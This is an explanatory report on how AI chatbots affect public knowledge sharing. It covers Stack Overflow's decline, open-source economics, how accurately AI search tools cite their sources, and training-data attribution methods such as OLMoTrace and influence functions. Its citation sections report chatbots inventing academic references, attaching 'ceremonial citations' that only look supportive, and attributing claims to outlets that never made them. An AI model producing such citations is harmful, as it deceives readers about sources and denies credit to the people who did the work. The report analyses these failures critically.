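### The fall in posting

Posting on Stack Overflow was already falling before ChatGPT. Users posted about 110,000 questions and answers a week in 2016 and about 60,000 in 2022, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate ChatGPT's effect. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) therefore compares the site with four others that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two of them, the Russian version of Stack Overflow and China's Segmentfault, also cover programming, but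 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two cover university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at in its first months.

They fitted this equation to weekly data from January 2022 to May 2023:

log(posts) = site constant + week constant + β × (Stack Overflow after ChatGPT) + error

The site constant accounts for differences in site size, and the week constant accounts for anything that affects all the sites at once, such as a holiday. β is therefore the extra change on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT came out. The estimate was −0.163, which means that posting over the six months was 1 − e^−0.163, or about 15%, lower than expected from the other sites. The gap widened as more people started using ChatGPT and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. The true effect was probably larger, because people in Russia and China could reach ChatGPT through a VPN, which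 would have reduced posting on the comparison sites as well.

ChatGPT replaced good posts as well as bad ones. The share of posts with more downvotes than upvotes hardly changed, and answers were as well received as before. First-time posters wrote only 8% fewer posts, compared with over 20% fewer for people with between one and 100 earlier posts and about 15% fewer for those with more than 100. But Burtch, Lee and Chen's *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), which used a different method, found a sharp fall among new users, so the early evidence on who stopped posting is mixed.

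The two studies agree more closely on how the decline varied by topic. Posts about Python and JavaScript fell more than average. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that languages with more public code on GitHub, part of ChatGPT's training data, tended to lose more posts.

These estimates describe the first months of an early chatbot. Nobody can extend them with the same method, because good models later became available in Russia and China and learned to do mathematics, which spoiled all four comparisons. The raw counts since then are dramatic enough:

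| Period | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the busiest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

PPC Land and KIberblick both counted Stack Overflow questions using the site's public database. KIberblick counted 969 questions posted in September 2026, compared with about 207,000 in March 2014. The counts vary a little depending on when someone runs the query, partly because the database leaves out deleted questions. For July 2026, PPC Land found 1,442 questions and KIberblick later found 1,175.

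AI can't explain the whole decline, since monthly questions fell by almost half between 2014 and ChatGPT's release. Many programmers blame the site's strict moderation. PPC Land cites a study of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met an obstacle such as closure, silence or unexplained downvotes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* (2025) notes that some programmers had moved their questions to chat services such as Discord. But the site still received 109,120 questions in the month ChatGPT came out, and fewer than 18,000 two years later. Meanwhile, Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to the company's surveys.

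In October 2026, Stack Overflow's senior vice-president for community responded to predictions of the site's demise by arguing that its knowledge still exists but programmers now reach it by other routes, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). This is a fair point about the archive, because counts of new questions don't measure how many people still read the old ones. However, the archive will gradually become less useful as programmers adopt tools that nobody has asked about in public.

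### Did people stop answering, or stop asking?

The simplest explanation for the fall in contributions is that people now take their questions to chatbots, which reply in seconds and don't close questions as duplicates. With fewer questions posted, there are fewer to answer, even for people who still want reputation points. The alternative explanation is that people stopped answering because they no longer got credit for it.

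The kinds of question that disappeared support the first explanation. Han and colleagues used an AI classifier to sort 54,600 questions about Python by difficulty. Basic questions made up about a third of the total before ChatGPT and under 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Easier questions fell most in subjects that already had many posts on the site, which are the subjects models would have learned best. Advanced questions also became scarcer despite their larger share, because the total shrank. If Python questions fell as fast as the rest, the number of advanced ones dropped by more than four-fifths.

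The comparison sites are also evidence against one version of the alternative explanation, that people stopped answering because they resented companies using their work without naming them. Contributors to the two mathematics sites had the same reason for resentment, since those sites belong to the Stack Exchange network that developers used for training. Yet posting held up better there, where ChatGPT was little use to people with questions. Burtch and colleagues found no effect on Reddit forums that cover subjects similar to Stack Overflow's. Reddit users also earn points for popular posts, although few would mention those points to an employer.

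Credit could still matter indirectly. People who answer for reputation need readers, and chatbots took many of them away. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions, and suggested that answering had become less worthwhile because fewer developers would see it. They also estimated that questions fell by about 10% and all posts by 15%, which implies a larger fall in answers, but the margins of error are too wide to make much of this difference. Harder questions also attract fewer answers, even from people who don't care about points.

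Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed different types of user from a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after. People who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers but asked as many questions as before. People who had mostly asked questions asked fewer but wrote as many answers as before, and their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's. Askers accepted a smaller share of these answers and a larger share of those by the habitual answerers. The habitual answerers were therefore writing less even though each answer was more likely to earn them the 15 points for acceptance. This fits poorly with the view that they left because they were getting less recognition, although they may have become choosier about which questions to answer, and acceptance doesn't show how many people read an answer.

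Some reports put more weight on recognition. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a study by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland. He tracked 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that high-reputation users were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) says experts are leaving because AI-written text makes it harder for readers to recognise the effort behind a good answer. That is plausible, but experts would also leave if they ran out of interesting questions, and we can't tell from their departure alone which reason applied.

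The site's public records could help show whether volunteers lost interest or people only stopped asking questions. Researchers could compare how many answers questions of the same difficulty and subject received before and after ChatGPT's release, and how quickly. If people only stopped asking, the remaining questions should get answers at least as fast, because more volunteers would be available for each. Slower answers would suggest that the volunteers had lost interest, but wouldn't explain why.

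Isolating the effect of credit would require an experiment that changes only credit. A chatbot company could recruit willing contributors and randomly choose half of them to be named when its system looks up their posts. It would tell that half how many people had seen their names, then count the answers both groups wrote over the next year. No existing study does anything like this, and Stack Overflow now receives so few questions that the experiment would need a more active site. For now, the evidence favours the view that most of the decline came from people using chatbots instead, though lost readership may also have given regular contributors a reason to leave.

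### Wikipedia

Wikipedia helps to separate the effect of losing readers from the effect of losing personal credit, because its articles have no bylines. The editors' names are in a page history that few readers open, so editors lose little recognition from readers when a chatbot omits their names. Even so, research that Kim and colleagues review found that page views and edits fell more for articles that closely overlapped with ChatGPT's responses. With fewer readers, fewer people notice and fix mistakes, which would reduce editing even if editors cared nothing for credit.

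Wikipedia's loss of readers is small so far compared with Stack Overflow's loss of questions. PPC Land reports that human traffic to Wikipedia fell by 8% in a year, while total visits rose because programs collecting its text more than made up the difference. An encyclopedia is also less vulnerable because editors can improve an article without waiting for someone to ask a question.

In November 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, asked AI developers to credit the human contributions behind their outputs and to pay for large-scale access through its commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise. The foundation was worried that fewer visits would bring in fewer new volunteers and donors. A link that people follow helps with this far more than a list of editors' names, and many contributors said in the 2009 survey that a link to the article was the credit they preferred.

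### How AI could shrink open source while using more of it

Open-source maintainers also depend on visitors. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of what happens when AI agents visit in place of people. In vibe coding, a user describes the program she wants and an agent chooses and combines the packages, so she may never learn which ones it used.

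The model works as follows:

1. A developer pays to build a package before she knows how good it will be. Once she knows, she decides whether to release it, which costs her time for documentation and upkeep. She releases it only if the number of users multiplied by her reward per user, π, covers that cost. The reward includes reputation, job offers, consulting work and sales of paid extras.
2. Each user works with the package directly or through an agent. The share who use an agent is v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ), where ζ is how productive the agent is compared with direct use and θ is how readily people switch. If θ is 3, an agent that is only a third more productive attracts 70% of users.
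3. Agents make new software cheaper to write, because developers build on existing packages too. When v is 70%, the cost of development falls by about 12%.
4. People who use an agent don't read the documentation, see what else the developer sells or learn her name. The model assumes they bring her nothing, so π falls in proportion to the share of direct users, (1 − v). When v is 70%, she loses 70% of her reward per user.
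5. The lost reward far outweighs the saving in cost, so fewer developers start projects and fewer release them.

In the long run, the number of released packages falls by the same 70%. With Koren and colleagues' preferred values, the formulas also imply that average quality falls by about 5% and users end up roughly a third worse off, despite having better tools. For the number of developers not to shrink, the reward per user could fall by at most 11%. The outcome is much better if only professional developers use agents and everyone else still visits the projects, because costs then fall but rewards don't.

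Most of the damage comes from step 4, which is an assumption. If users with agents brought in 84% as much as direct users, the number of developers would hold steady. The model also assumes that developers release code only for the reward from its users. Many write software because they need it themselves, and job searches seem to account for only about 5% of open-source activity. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' work, and an employer who needs a package will keep paying for it whether or not anyone reads the documentation. The model takes one of its key values, for how easily users swap one package for another, from a study of video games.

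The model therefore explains well how open source could shrink, but it can't reliably predict by how much. It applies best to small independent projects that depend on their audience. Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to use, much as Spotify pays musicians, alongside grants and corporate licences.

### Tailwind

Their main example is Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages. Downloads have risen steadily, but its creator, Adam Wathan, said in January 2026 that traffic to the documentation was down about 40% since early 2023 and revenue was "down close to 80%". The company makes money by selling ready-made page components, which many customers discover while reading the documentation. Wathan had just laid off three-quarters of the company's engineering team.

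The figures are Wathan's own and can't be checked against public accounts, though the layoffs make a severe loss of income easy to believe. The cause is harder to establish. Revenue fell twice as far as traffic, so the missing visitors can't account for the whole drop unless they were unusually likely to buy. AI agents also compete with the product itself, since they can produce a decent pricing page or menu on request. And because Tailwind sold lifetime access to its components for a single payment, it constantly needed new customers even before agents arrived.

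Koren and colleagues also show that the number of Stack Overflow questions about Tailwind fell while its downloads rose. This adds little, because the site received fewer questions about nearly everything.

Lack of credit was not Tailwind's problem. Projects that install it name it in their package lists, and Wathan described it as "more popular than ever". Even if an agent named Tailwind every time it used the toolkit, the company would benefit only if the reader then visited the site and bought something.

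## Citations in AI search tools

AI search tools give readers links, which could send some people back to sites like Tailwind's. These retrieval citations lead to pages the tool looked up while answering, not to the pages its model learned from in training. They are the most practical form of credit in AI products because developers can provide them today, but they often lead to the wrong page or to no page at all. Even a correct link may credit someone who had little to do with the idea.

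### How a tool attaches links to an answer

Without retrieval, a language model answers from what it absorbed in training. With retrieval, software first fetches documents and places passages from them in the model's input, beside the user's question. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes the process:

1. Claude reads the question and decides whether to search.
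2. If it does, it writes a query, and Anthropic's software runs the search. Claude can then search again. A single fact usually takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more.
3. The results go into Claude's input. In newer versions, Claude first writes and runs a small program to filter out irrelevant material.
4. Claude writes the answer. Each citation contains the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the passage.

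In Anthropic's example, Claude looks up the birth date of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. It answers 30 April 1916 and links the claim to Wikipedia.

The decision in step 1 strongly affects who gets credit. Claude searches for news, prices and other things that may have changed since its training. It answers directly when a question concerns "stable knowledge", which Anthropic says includes mathematics, basic science and coding concepts. An answer without a search has no retrieval citations, so the people who worked out a proof technique or explained a coding trick on Stack Overflow will often get no link. A company that builds on Claude can tell it to search more readily, but searches cost $10 per thousand, plus the cost of processing the results.

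Anthropic's *Citations* describes a related feature for documents the user supplies. Software splits each document into sentences. When Claude makes a claim, it produces a short pointer to one or more of those sentences, and the software copies their text from the document. In an earlier version of *Citations*, Anthropic guaranteed that each pointer would lead to a real place in the documents, but it can't guarantee that the passage supports the claim.

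Other developers, such as Pleias, which makes small open-source models, let the model write the quotation itself. Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* notes that the quotation may then differ from the source. Similarly, a model that writes out a link can invent the web address.

### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined the two standard measures of how well links support an answer in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation recall is the share of claims that are fully supported by their links. Citation precision is the share of links that support the claim they are attached to. Liu and colleagues treated each sentence as one claim and required a source even for obvious facts, because a model can get those wrong too.

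Sometimes two links each support half of a claim. Both count towards precision if together they support all of it and no link does so alone. Without this rule, a tool would lose marks for combining sources.

Suppose a tool answers a question about a bridge with five claims and six links:

| Claim | What the links contain | Do they fully support the claim? | Links that count towards precision |
|---|---|---|---|
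| It opened in 1932. | A gives the date; B describes a different bridge | Yes | A |
| It is 500 metres long and has six lanes. | C gives the length; D gives the lanes | Yes | C and D |
| A local engineer designed it. | E confirms this | Yes | E |
| It cost £4 million and took five years. | F gives only the cost | No | None |
| It is the busiest bridge in the country. | No link | No | None |

The links fully support three of the five claims, so recall is 60%. Four of the six links count, so precision is about 67%. A tool could raise its recall by attaching twenty links to every sentence, but most would be irrelevant, so its precision would fall sharply.

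Neither measure tests whether a claim is true. If page A has the wrong date, the first claim still counts as supported. The measures also don't test whether the original source gets credit, since page A could be a travel blog that copied the date from a historian without naming her.

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search tools in early 2023 and had 34 people judge the answers. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Recall ranged from 11% for YouChat to 69% for Perplexity. Bing Chat had the highest precision, but the judges found its answers the least useful. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it closely copied web pages about biological evolution, so the links supported the text but the text didn't answer the question. Four tools are weak evidence of a general trade-off between precision and usefulness,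 and all four have since changed or disappeared.

### Who gets the credit for a news story

Most of the larger tests since then have used news, where the publisher of a story is fairly easy to establish. Of these, the one that tested credit most directly was run by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. In February 2025 it gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles and asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The centre chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong 37% of the time and Grok 3 94%. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to error pages.

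Some links worked but credited the wrong site. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, yet for three of ten Tribune articles its paid version linked to copies on other sites. These links would score perfectly on precision, because a copy supports a claim as well as the original, but the Tribune loses the visit. Licensing deals did not guarantee credit. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner had a deal with OpenAI, and gave no link for that one.

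Few people paste a paragraph into a chatbot to ask who published it, and the centre ran each query only once. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, led a test with more ordinary questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" Journalists from 22 broadcasters judged 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 31% of the answers had a significant sourcing problem, such as a link that didn't support the claim or no link at all. The rate was 72% for Gemini and between 15% and 24% for the others.

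Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called some links "ceremonial citations" because they made an answer look well researched without supporting it. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, but the answer referred to only three of them. The other six included a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak.

In another answer, Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to Wikipedia but gave no link. The Wikipedia article credited "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled piece in Le Monde. A reader trying to find out who first made the claim would probably have given up there.

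Gemini also credited broadcasters with things they hadn't reported. In an answer about the Los Angeles fires, it told testers at CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, what "CBC News reports" had found, but none of its five links went to CBC. The test may have encouraged this, because testers asked the tool in every question to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The judges also had a stake in the result, since they were assessing how AI companies treated their employers' work, and CBC is suing OpenAI, but a broken link is a fault regardless of who finds it. In the BBC's own figures, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in this one.

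By February 2026 chatbots were much better at answering questions about the news. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from that day's BBC stories. The best chatbots got about 95% right. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 almost never linked to the BBC, while Grok 4 did so in 28.5% of its answers.

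The BBC tells AI companies to keep their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, off its site, and has threatened to sue companies that don't. Stanford HAI thinks chatbots differ in how often they link to the BBC largely because some companies comply and others don't, and the chatbots that comply credit it least. A publisher that blocks crawlers can therefore keep its text from a chatbot, but the chatbot still gets the facts from other outlets and links to them instead.

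In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested four chatbots on 140 Canadian articles from the same month. They asked a general question about each article's topic, without mentioning the outlet or asking for sources. Depending on the chatbot, between 54% and 81% of answers covered some of the article's distinctive reporting. About half of all answers linked to a Canadian news site, but each chatbot named the outlet that published the article in only 1% to 16% of its answers. An AI tool did much of the grading, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the gap between linking and naming.

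That gap varied between chatbots. Gemini linked to a Canadian news site in 69% of its answers but named a Canadian source in the text of only 2%. ChatGPT linked to one in 29% and named one in 54%. Gemini's approach is better for a newsroom that needs visitors, while ChatGPT's is better for a newsroom's reputation among people who never click the links.

When Bridgman and Owen named the outlet in the question and asked for citations, the chatbots named it in 74% to 97% of answers. Bridgman and Owen conclude that companies could provide meaningful attribution now if they chose to. They are probably right about links, but the naming figures are weak support for this conclusion, because repeating a name the user has just typed is far easier than working out who broke a story.

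### Pages that a tool reads but doesn't cite

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages that AI search tools read with the pages they cited, using 13,929 answers from March and April 2025 taken from LMArena, a site where people compare AI models. Nearly a third of all the answers, and 92% of Gemini's, cited nothing. The median answer from Perplexity's models drew on ten pages and cited five.

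Strauss and colleagues call the difference between the pages an AI search tool reads and the pages it cites an "attribution gap", and treat it as exploitation. That goes too far, because a tool doesn't owe credit to every page it reads. A researcher who opens ten papers and uses five will cite only those five. Strauss and colleagues counted every page in a tool's log as relevant, which probably overstates the gap for Perplexity. OpenAI's logs seem to list only the pages its models went on to cite, which understates its gap.

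Their comparison of different models answering the same question is more convincing. The models added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations for each additional page they read. Since the questions were identical, much of this difference must come from how developers set up search and citations. A tool at the low end could plausibly cite twice as many of its sources without any new technology.

A developer could also test whether a retrieved page affected the answer by removing the page and running the question again. Testing every passage this way might take hundreds of runs for one answer. Creative Commons describes two shortcuts. ContextCite removes random sets of passages and estimates the effect of each passage from the results. AttriBoT removes large blocks first and then looks more closely at the blocks that made a difference. Both methods cover only the sources in the model's input, and tracing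 an answer to its training data is much harder.

### Invented references and famous papers

Chatbots became notorious for inventing academic references before most of them could search. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder had ChatGPT write 84 short papers and checked the 636 references in them. They found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were to works that didn't exist. A model that writes a reference without searching for it puts together a plausible author, title and journal, and doesn't check that the paper exists.

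Retrieval largely solves this problem when software attaches the links, because the tool can cite only what it has fetched. It doesn't help when a researcher uses a model without search and never looks up the references. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of biomedical papers that suggests this still happens.

A list of real references can still be unfair. In 2025 Andres Algaba and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest about 275,000 references for 10,000 papers. The model consistently favoured papers that were already highly cited, an automated version of the Matthew effect. This is unsurprising, because famous papers appear in far more of the training text than obscure ones. GPT-4o suggested the references without searching, so the result may not apply to search tools, whose choices depend partly on how their search engines rank pages. But a researcher who asks for "the main papers" on a subject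 and copies the list will add citations to the papers that already have the most.

A reference can also be real and relevant but out of date. For example, a retracted paper may support the claim it is cited for and still mislead the reader. Creative Commons reports that participants at a workshop in Cambridge wanted AI answers to show when a journal has retracted a paper.

### What a correct link leaves out

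Suppose a student asks a search tool how to use the Mellin transform on the sphere-packing problem, and it links to lecture notes that explain the step clearly. The link is correct and probably the most helpful one for her. But the model may have learned the step in training from Cohn and Miller's 2016 paper, or from several later papers that repeat it, and the lecturer may not have named the person who thought of it first. The lecturer gets credit for a good explanation, but Miller gets credit only if the notes mention him and the student reads that far.

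Creative Commons acknowledges that a link corroborates a claim but doesn't show that the page caused the model to make it. In its March brief, it adds that even when a tool summarises an article it has just fetched, the answer can include facts from training without naming their sources.

For their audit, Bridgman and Owen turned off search and asked the chatbots about 2,267 Canadian news stories. Judging by their answers, the chatbots knew at least something about 74% of the stories from before their training ended, and 92% of those answers named no source. Turning on search would add links to some of these answers but would not reveal where the chatbots had learned the stories.

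Links also omit details about the page itself. Creative Commons recommends giving a work's title, author, source and licence. Claude's web citations have fields for the title and address but none for the author or licence.

### How often readers click

In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, a comment piece for the trade magazine Press Gazette, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. People may overstate how often they check sources, and someone who clicks once a month could truthfully say they click through.

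Records of what people do suggest much lower figures. The Pew Research Center tracked the Google searches of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on about 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for questions with short answers, where people might not have clicked a result anyway. Either way, the links in the summaries led few readers to the cited pages.

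AI search tools may send few readers even to the publishers that receive the most visits from them. Perplexity sent the New York Times 146,000 visits in January 2025, more than it sent any other news site, according to Press Gazette figures quoted by CJR. That is a small number for a newspaper with millions of subscribers. A link that nobody follows can still show readers that a source exists, but it does little for an author who is named only on the linked page.

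### The case for doing it anyway

Creative Commons argues that AI systems can credit the sources they use, "not perfectly, and not always, but enough and improving", and so rejects the excuse that the technology makes missing credit unavoidable. The evidence supports this for retrieved pages, since some tools already cite far more of what they read than others. Creative Commons also expects customer pressure to help, because buyers in law, medicine and finance increasingly want a record of what an answer was based on.

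It attaches several conditions, including that credit should reach people who publish under open licences or in the public domain, not only publishers that sign deals with AI companies, and that lawmakers should avoid overly burdensome rules, especially for open-source and non-commercial developers. The concern about burden is reasonable for training data, where a small developer may know only the web address a text came from. It is weaker for retrieval, because a tool that has just fetched a page already has the address.

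Creative Commons also calls good attribution "necessary but insufficient", because a site can be linked and still lose visitors. It points to a Wikimedia framework in which AI answers would show how many references and contributors an article has, and invite readers to edit or donate. This might work better for Wikipedia than a link alone, because readers could learn that the article needs volunteers without opening it.

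In June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to take steps to attribute the content in its search results clearly and accurately, and to explain its methods to users, though attribution doesn't guarantee that users will visit the sources.

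## OLMoTrace and the tracing of outputs to training data

Retrieval citations cover only the pages that an AI tool looks up while answering. Crediting authors whose work a model learned from in training requires training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training document contributed to an output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler tool, *OLMoTrace*, which finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. They built it at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, for the institute's own OLMo models.

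### How OLMoTrace finds matches

One of these models, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Reading through all of that for every answer would take far too long, so the software prepares an index in advance and works from it:

1. **Index the corpus.** The software takes every position in the training data and sorts the positions into dictionary order by the text that follows them. It can then look up any phrase in about 40 steps, much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary.
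2. **Find the longest matches.** For each position in the answer, the software looks up all the text from there to the end. The training data will rarely contain the whole of it, but the passage that shares the longest opening with it must be next to it in the sorted list, so one look-up is enough. A match can't run past the end of a sentence, and the software drops any match that lies inside a longer one.
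3. **Keep the rarest.** The software multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match. A low result means that the match is long or contains unusual words. It keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer.
4. **Fetch the documents.** It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
5. **Rank the documents.** It uses BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, to score how well each document fits the user's question and the model's answer. The user sees the matching passages highlighted beside a list of documents.

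Liu and colleagues timed the tool on 98 conversations, in which the answers averaged 458 tokens. Finding the matches and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds per answer on a machine without graphics chips. They also had GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. The top document scored 1.82 on average and the top five 1.50, where 2 means that a document is on the right topic but too specific or in a slightly different context. They had used GPT-4o's ratings to choose the tool's settings, so these scores may be slightly inflated, but a human expert who rated an earlier version gave similar scores, 1.90 and 1.43.

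### Why a match isn't proof of influence

In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the phrase "I'm going on an adventure". OLMoTrace found the phrase in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model may have learned it there or from another document, or it may have put five common words together. The phrase probably didn't originate in the fan fiction, since Bilbo shouts it in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*.

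In another example, the model solved a competition problem by calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The same line of arithmetic appears in its training data, but nobody would expect credit for it.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or citations for it. The random choice in step 4 makes the tool especially unreliable for finding an original source. If a phrase appears in a thousand documents, the one that used it first has a 1% chance of being among the ten the tool fetches. OLMoTrace also misses any author whose point the model put in different words. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) makes the similar point that text matching can't trace style, even where it works for facts.

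OLMoTrace needs the model's complete training data. Ai2 publishes its data, but Wührl and colleagues point out that commercial AI services don't disclose theirs. A company could run the same search privately on its own data, but outsiders would have to trust that the search was complete. Showing users the results would also reveal parts of the data, which might include personal details or copyrighted text.

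### What would change without the document

Researchers usually define influence by a counterfactual: how would the output change if the developer had trained the same model without the document? They often measure the change by the model's loss on the output, a number that gets lower as the model finds the output more likely:

influence of a document = loss after training without it − loss after training with it

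If the loss is 2.0 with the document and 2.3 without it, the document's influence is 0.3. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this counterfactual the gold standard, but says calculating it exactly is infeasible because it requires a new training run for each document. For OLMo, that would mean 3.2 billion runs.

Checking even a few estimates this way takes a lot of computing. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used about 5,700 hours of GPU time to check their estimates by retraining, although their models were trained on at most about 100 million tokens. Retraining can also fail to reveal the effect of a single document, because two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models unless the researcher fixes every random choice.

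The definition also gives odd results when documents repeat one another. Suppose an original paper and a later restatement each explain a method well enough for the model to learn it. Removing just one changes almost nothing, so each has an influence near zero, even though the model would not have learned the method without at least one of them. A famous idea explained on thousands of web pages is therefore likely to have no influential source by this measure.

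### Approximating influence with gradients

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. For each document, the software calculates a gradient, a list of how quickly the loss on that document would rise if each parameter increased. It then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction to reduce the loss.

Researchers can calculate a gradient for the model's output in the same way. If the output's gradient and a document's gradient point in similar directions, a training step on the document also makes the output more likely. The output's loss falls by approximately:

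score = step size × (output's gradient · document's gradient)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results.

In a hypothetical example, a model has two parameters, an output has a gradient of (1, 2), and the step size is 0.1. There are three documents. The first is a paper that introduced an idea, the second restates the idea a few years later, and the third covers a related subject.

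| Document | Gradient | Dot product with (1, 2) | Score | Dot product divided by both gradients' lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | (3, 0) | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Later restatement | (1, 1) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Related paper | (−1, 1) | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |

The original and the restatement both score 0.3. The formula doesn't use dates or any record of who read whom, so it can't rank the original first.

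Many methods divide by the lengths of the gradients, as in the last column, to stop documents with unusually large gradients from dominating the results. The restatement then scores more than twice as high as the original. This could be correct as a measure of influence, because a clear textbook chapter may well teach a model more than the difficult paper it explains. But it would be the wrong way to decide whom to cite for the idea.

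The simple score also ignores how the rest of the training data would respond to the change. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, correct for this with a matrix called the Hessian:

influence score = output's gradient · (inverse Hessian × document's gradient)

The Hessian describes how the gradients change with the parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, it would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC, TRAK and TrackStar. The theory also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but language model developers rarely try to reach it.

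### How well the scores predict retraining

The usual test is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model many times, each time leaving out a different random subset of the training data, such as 1%. They then compare the actual change in the loss on an output with the change predicted from the documents' scores. A result of 1 means the predictions put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means they did no better than chance.

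The method in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backwards through every step of training to calculate how each document affected the result, whereas most methods use only the finished model's gradients. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on the fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) of Gemma-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. When they removed 1% of the data, MAGIC achieved a near-perfect score of 0.97, while the older methods they tried did no better than guessing.

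Tracing one output with this method takes three to five times as much computation as the training run itself, which makes it impractical for a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day. In the Gemma test, the method covered only the fine-tuning data, but a model learns most of what it knows about mathematics or programming in pretraining, the much longer first stage. The predictions also became less accurate as the researchers removed more data.

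In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computation needed by tracing combinations of outputs. They fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter model on 2,048 examples and traced 500 outputs. Working backwards through training once for each output scored 0.995. Their method scored 0.55 with a fifth as many backward passes and 0.39 with a tenth. These results beat the other low-computation methods, but a score of 0.39 is a weak basis for deciding which individual authors deserve credit.

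For pretraining, the best result comes from *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026), which divides the training data into as many as 1,000 overlapping groups. For each group, it learns a small adjustment to the model's internal activity that imitates the effect of training on that group. It then infers the effects of individual documents from the effects of the groups, much as a laboratory can identify a few infected people from pooled blood samples. On models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE predicted the results of retraining better than the other methods tested and ran more than 12 times as fast as the strongest of them.

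Those models are far smaller than a commercial chatbot. STRIDE also assumes that only a few documents matter to each output and that their effects add up. The second assumption fails when an original and a restatement can replace each other, because removing both has a far larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

Researchers can now compute influence scores for large models. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) worked with OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. At that size, the gradient for one training example takes up 62.4 gigabytes. They compress it to 115.6 kilobytes by keeping only the most informative directions and recording little more than a plus or minus sign for each. Processing an example takes about a quarter of a second on one graphics chip.

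At that rate, Ai2 could process all 3.2 billion of OLMo's training documents in about nine days with 1,000 chips, and the results would fill roughly 370 terabytes. These are rough estimates, since pretraining documents may be longer than the test examples, but a large AI company could clearly afford it.

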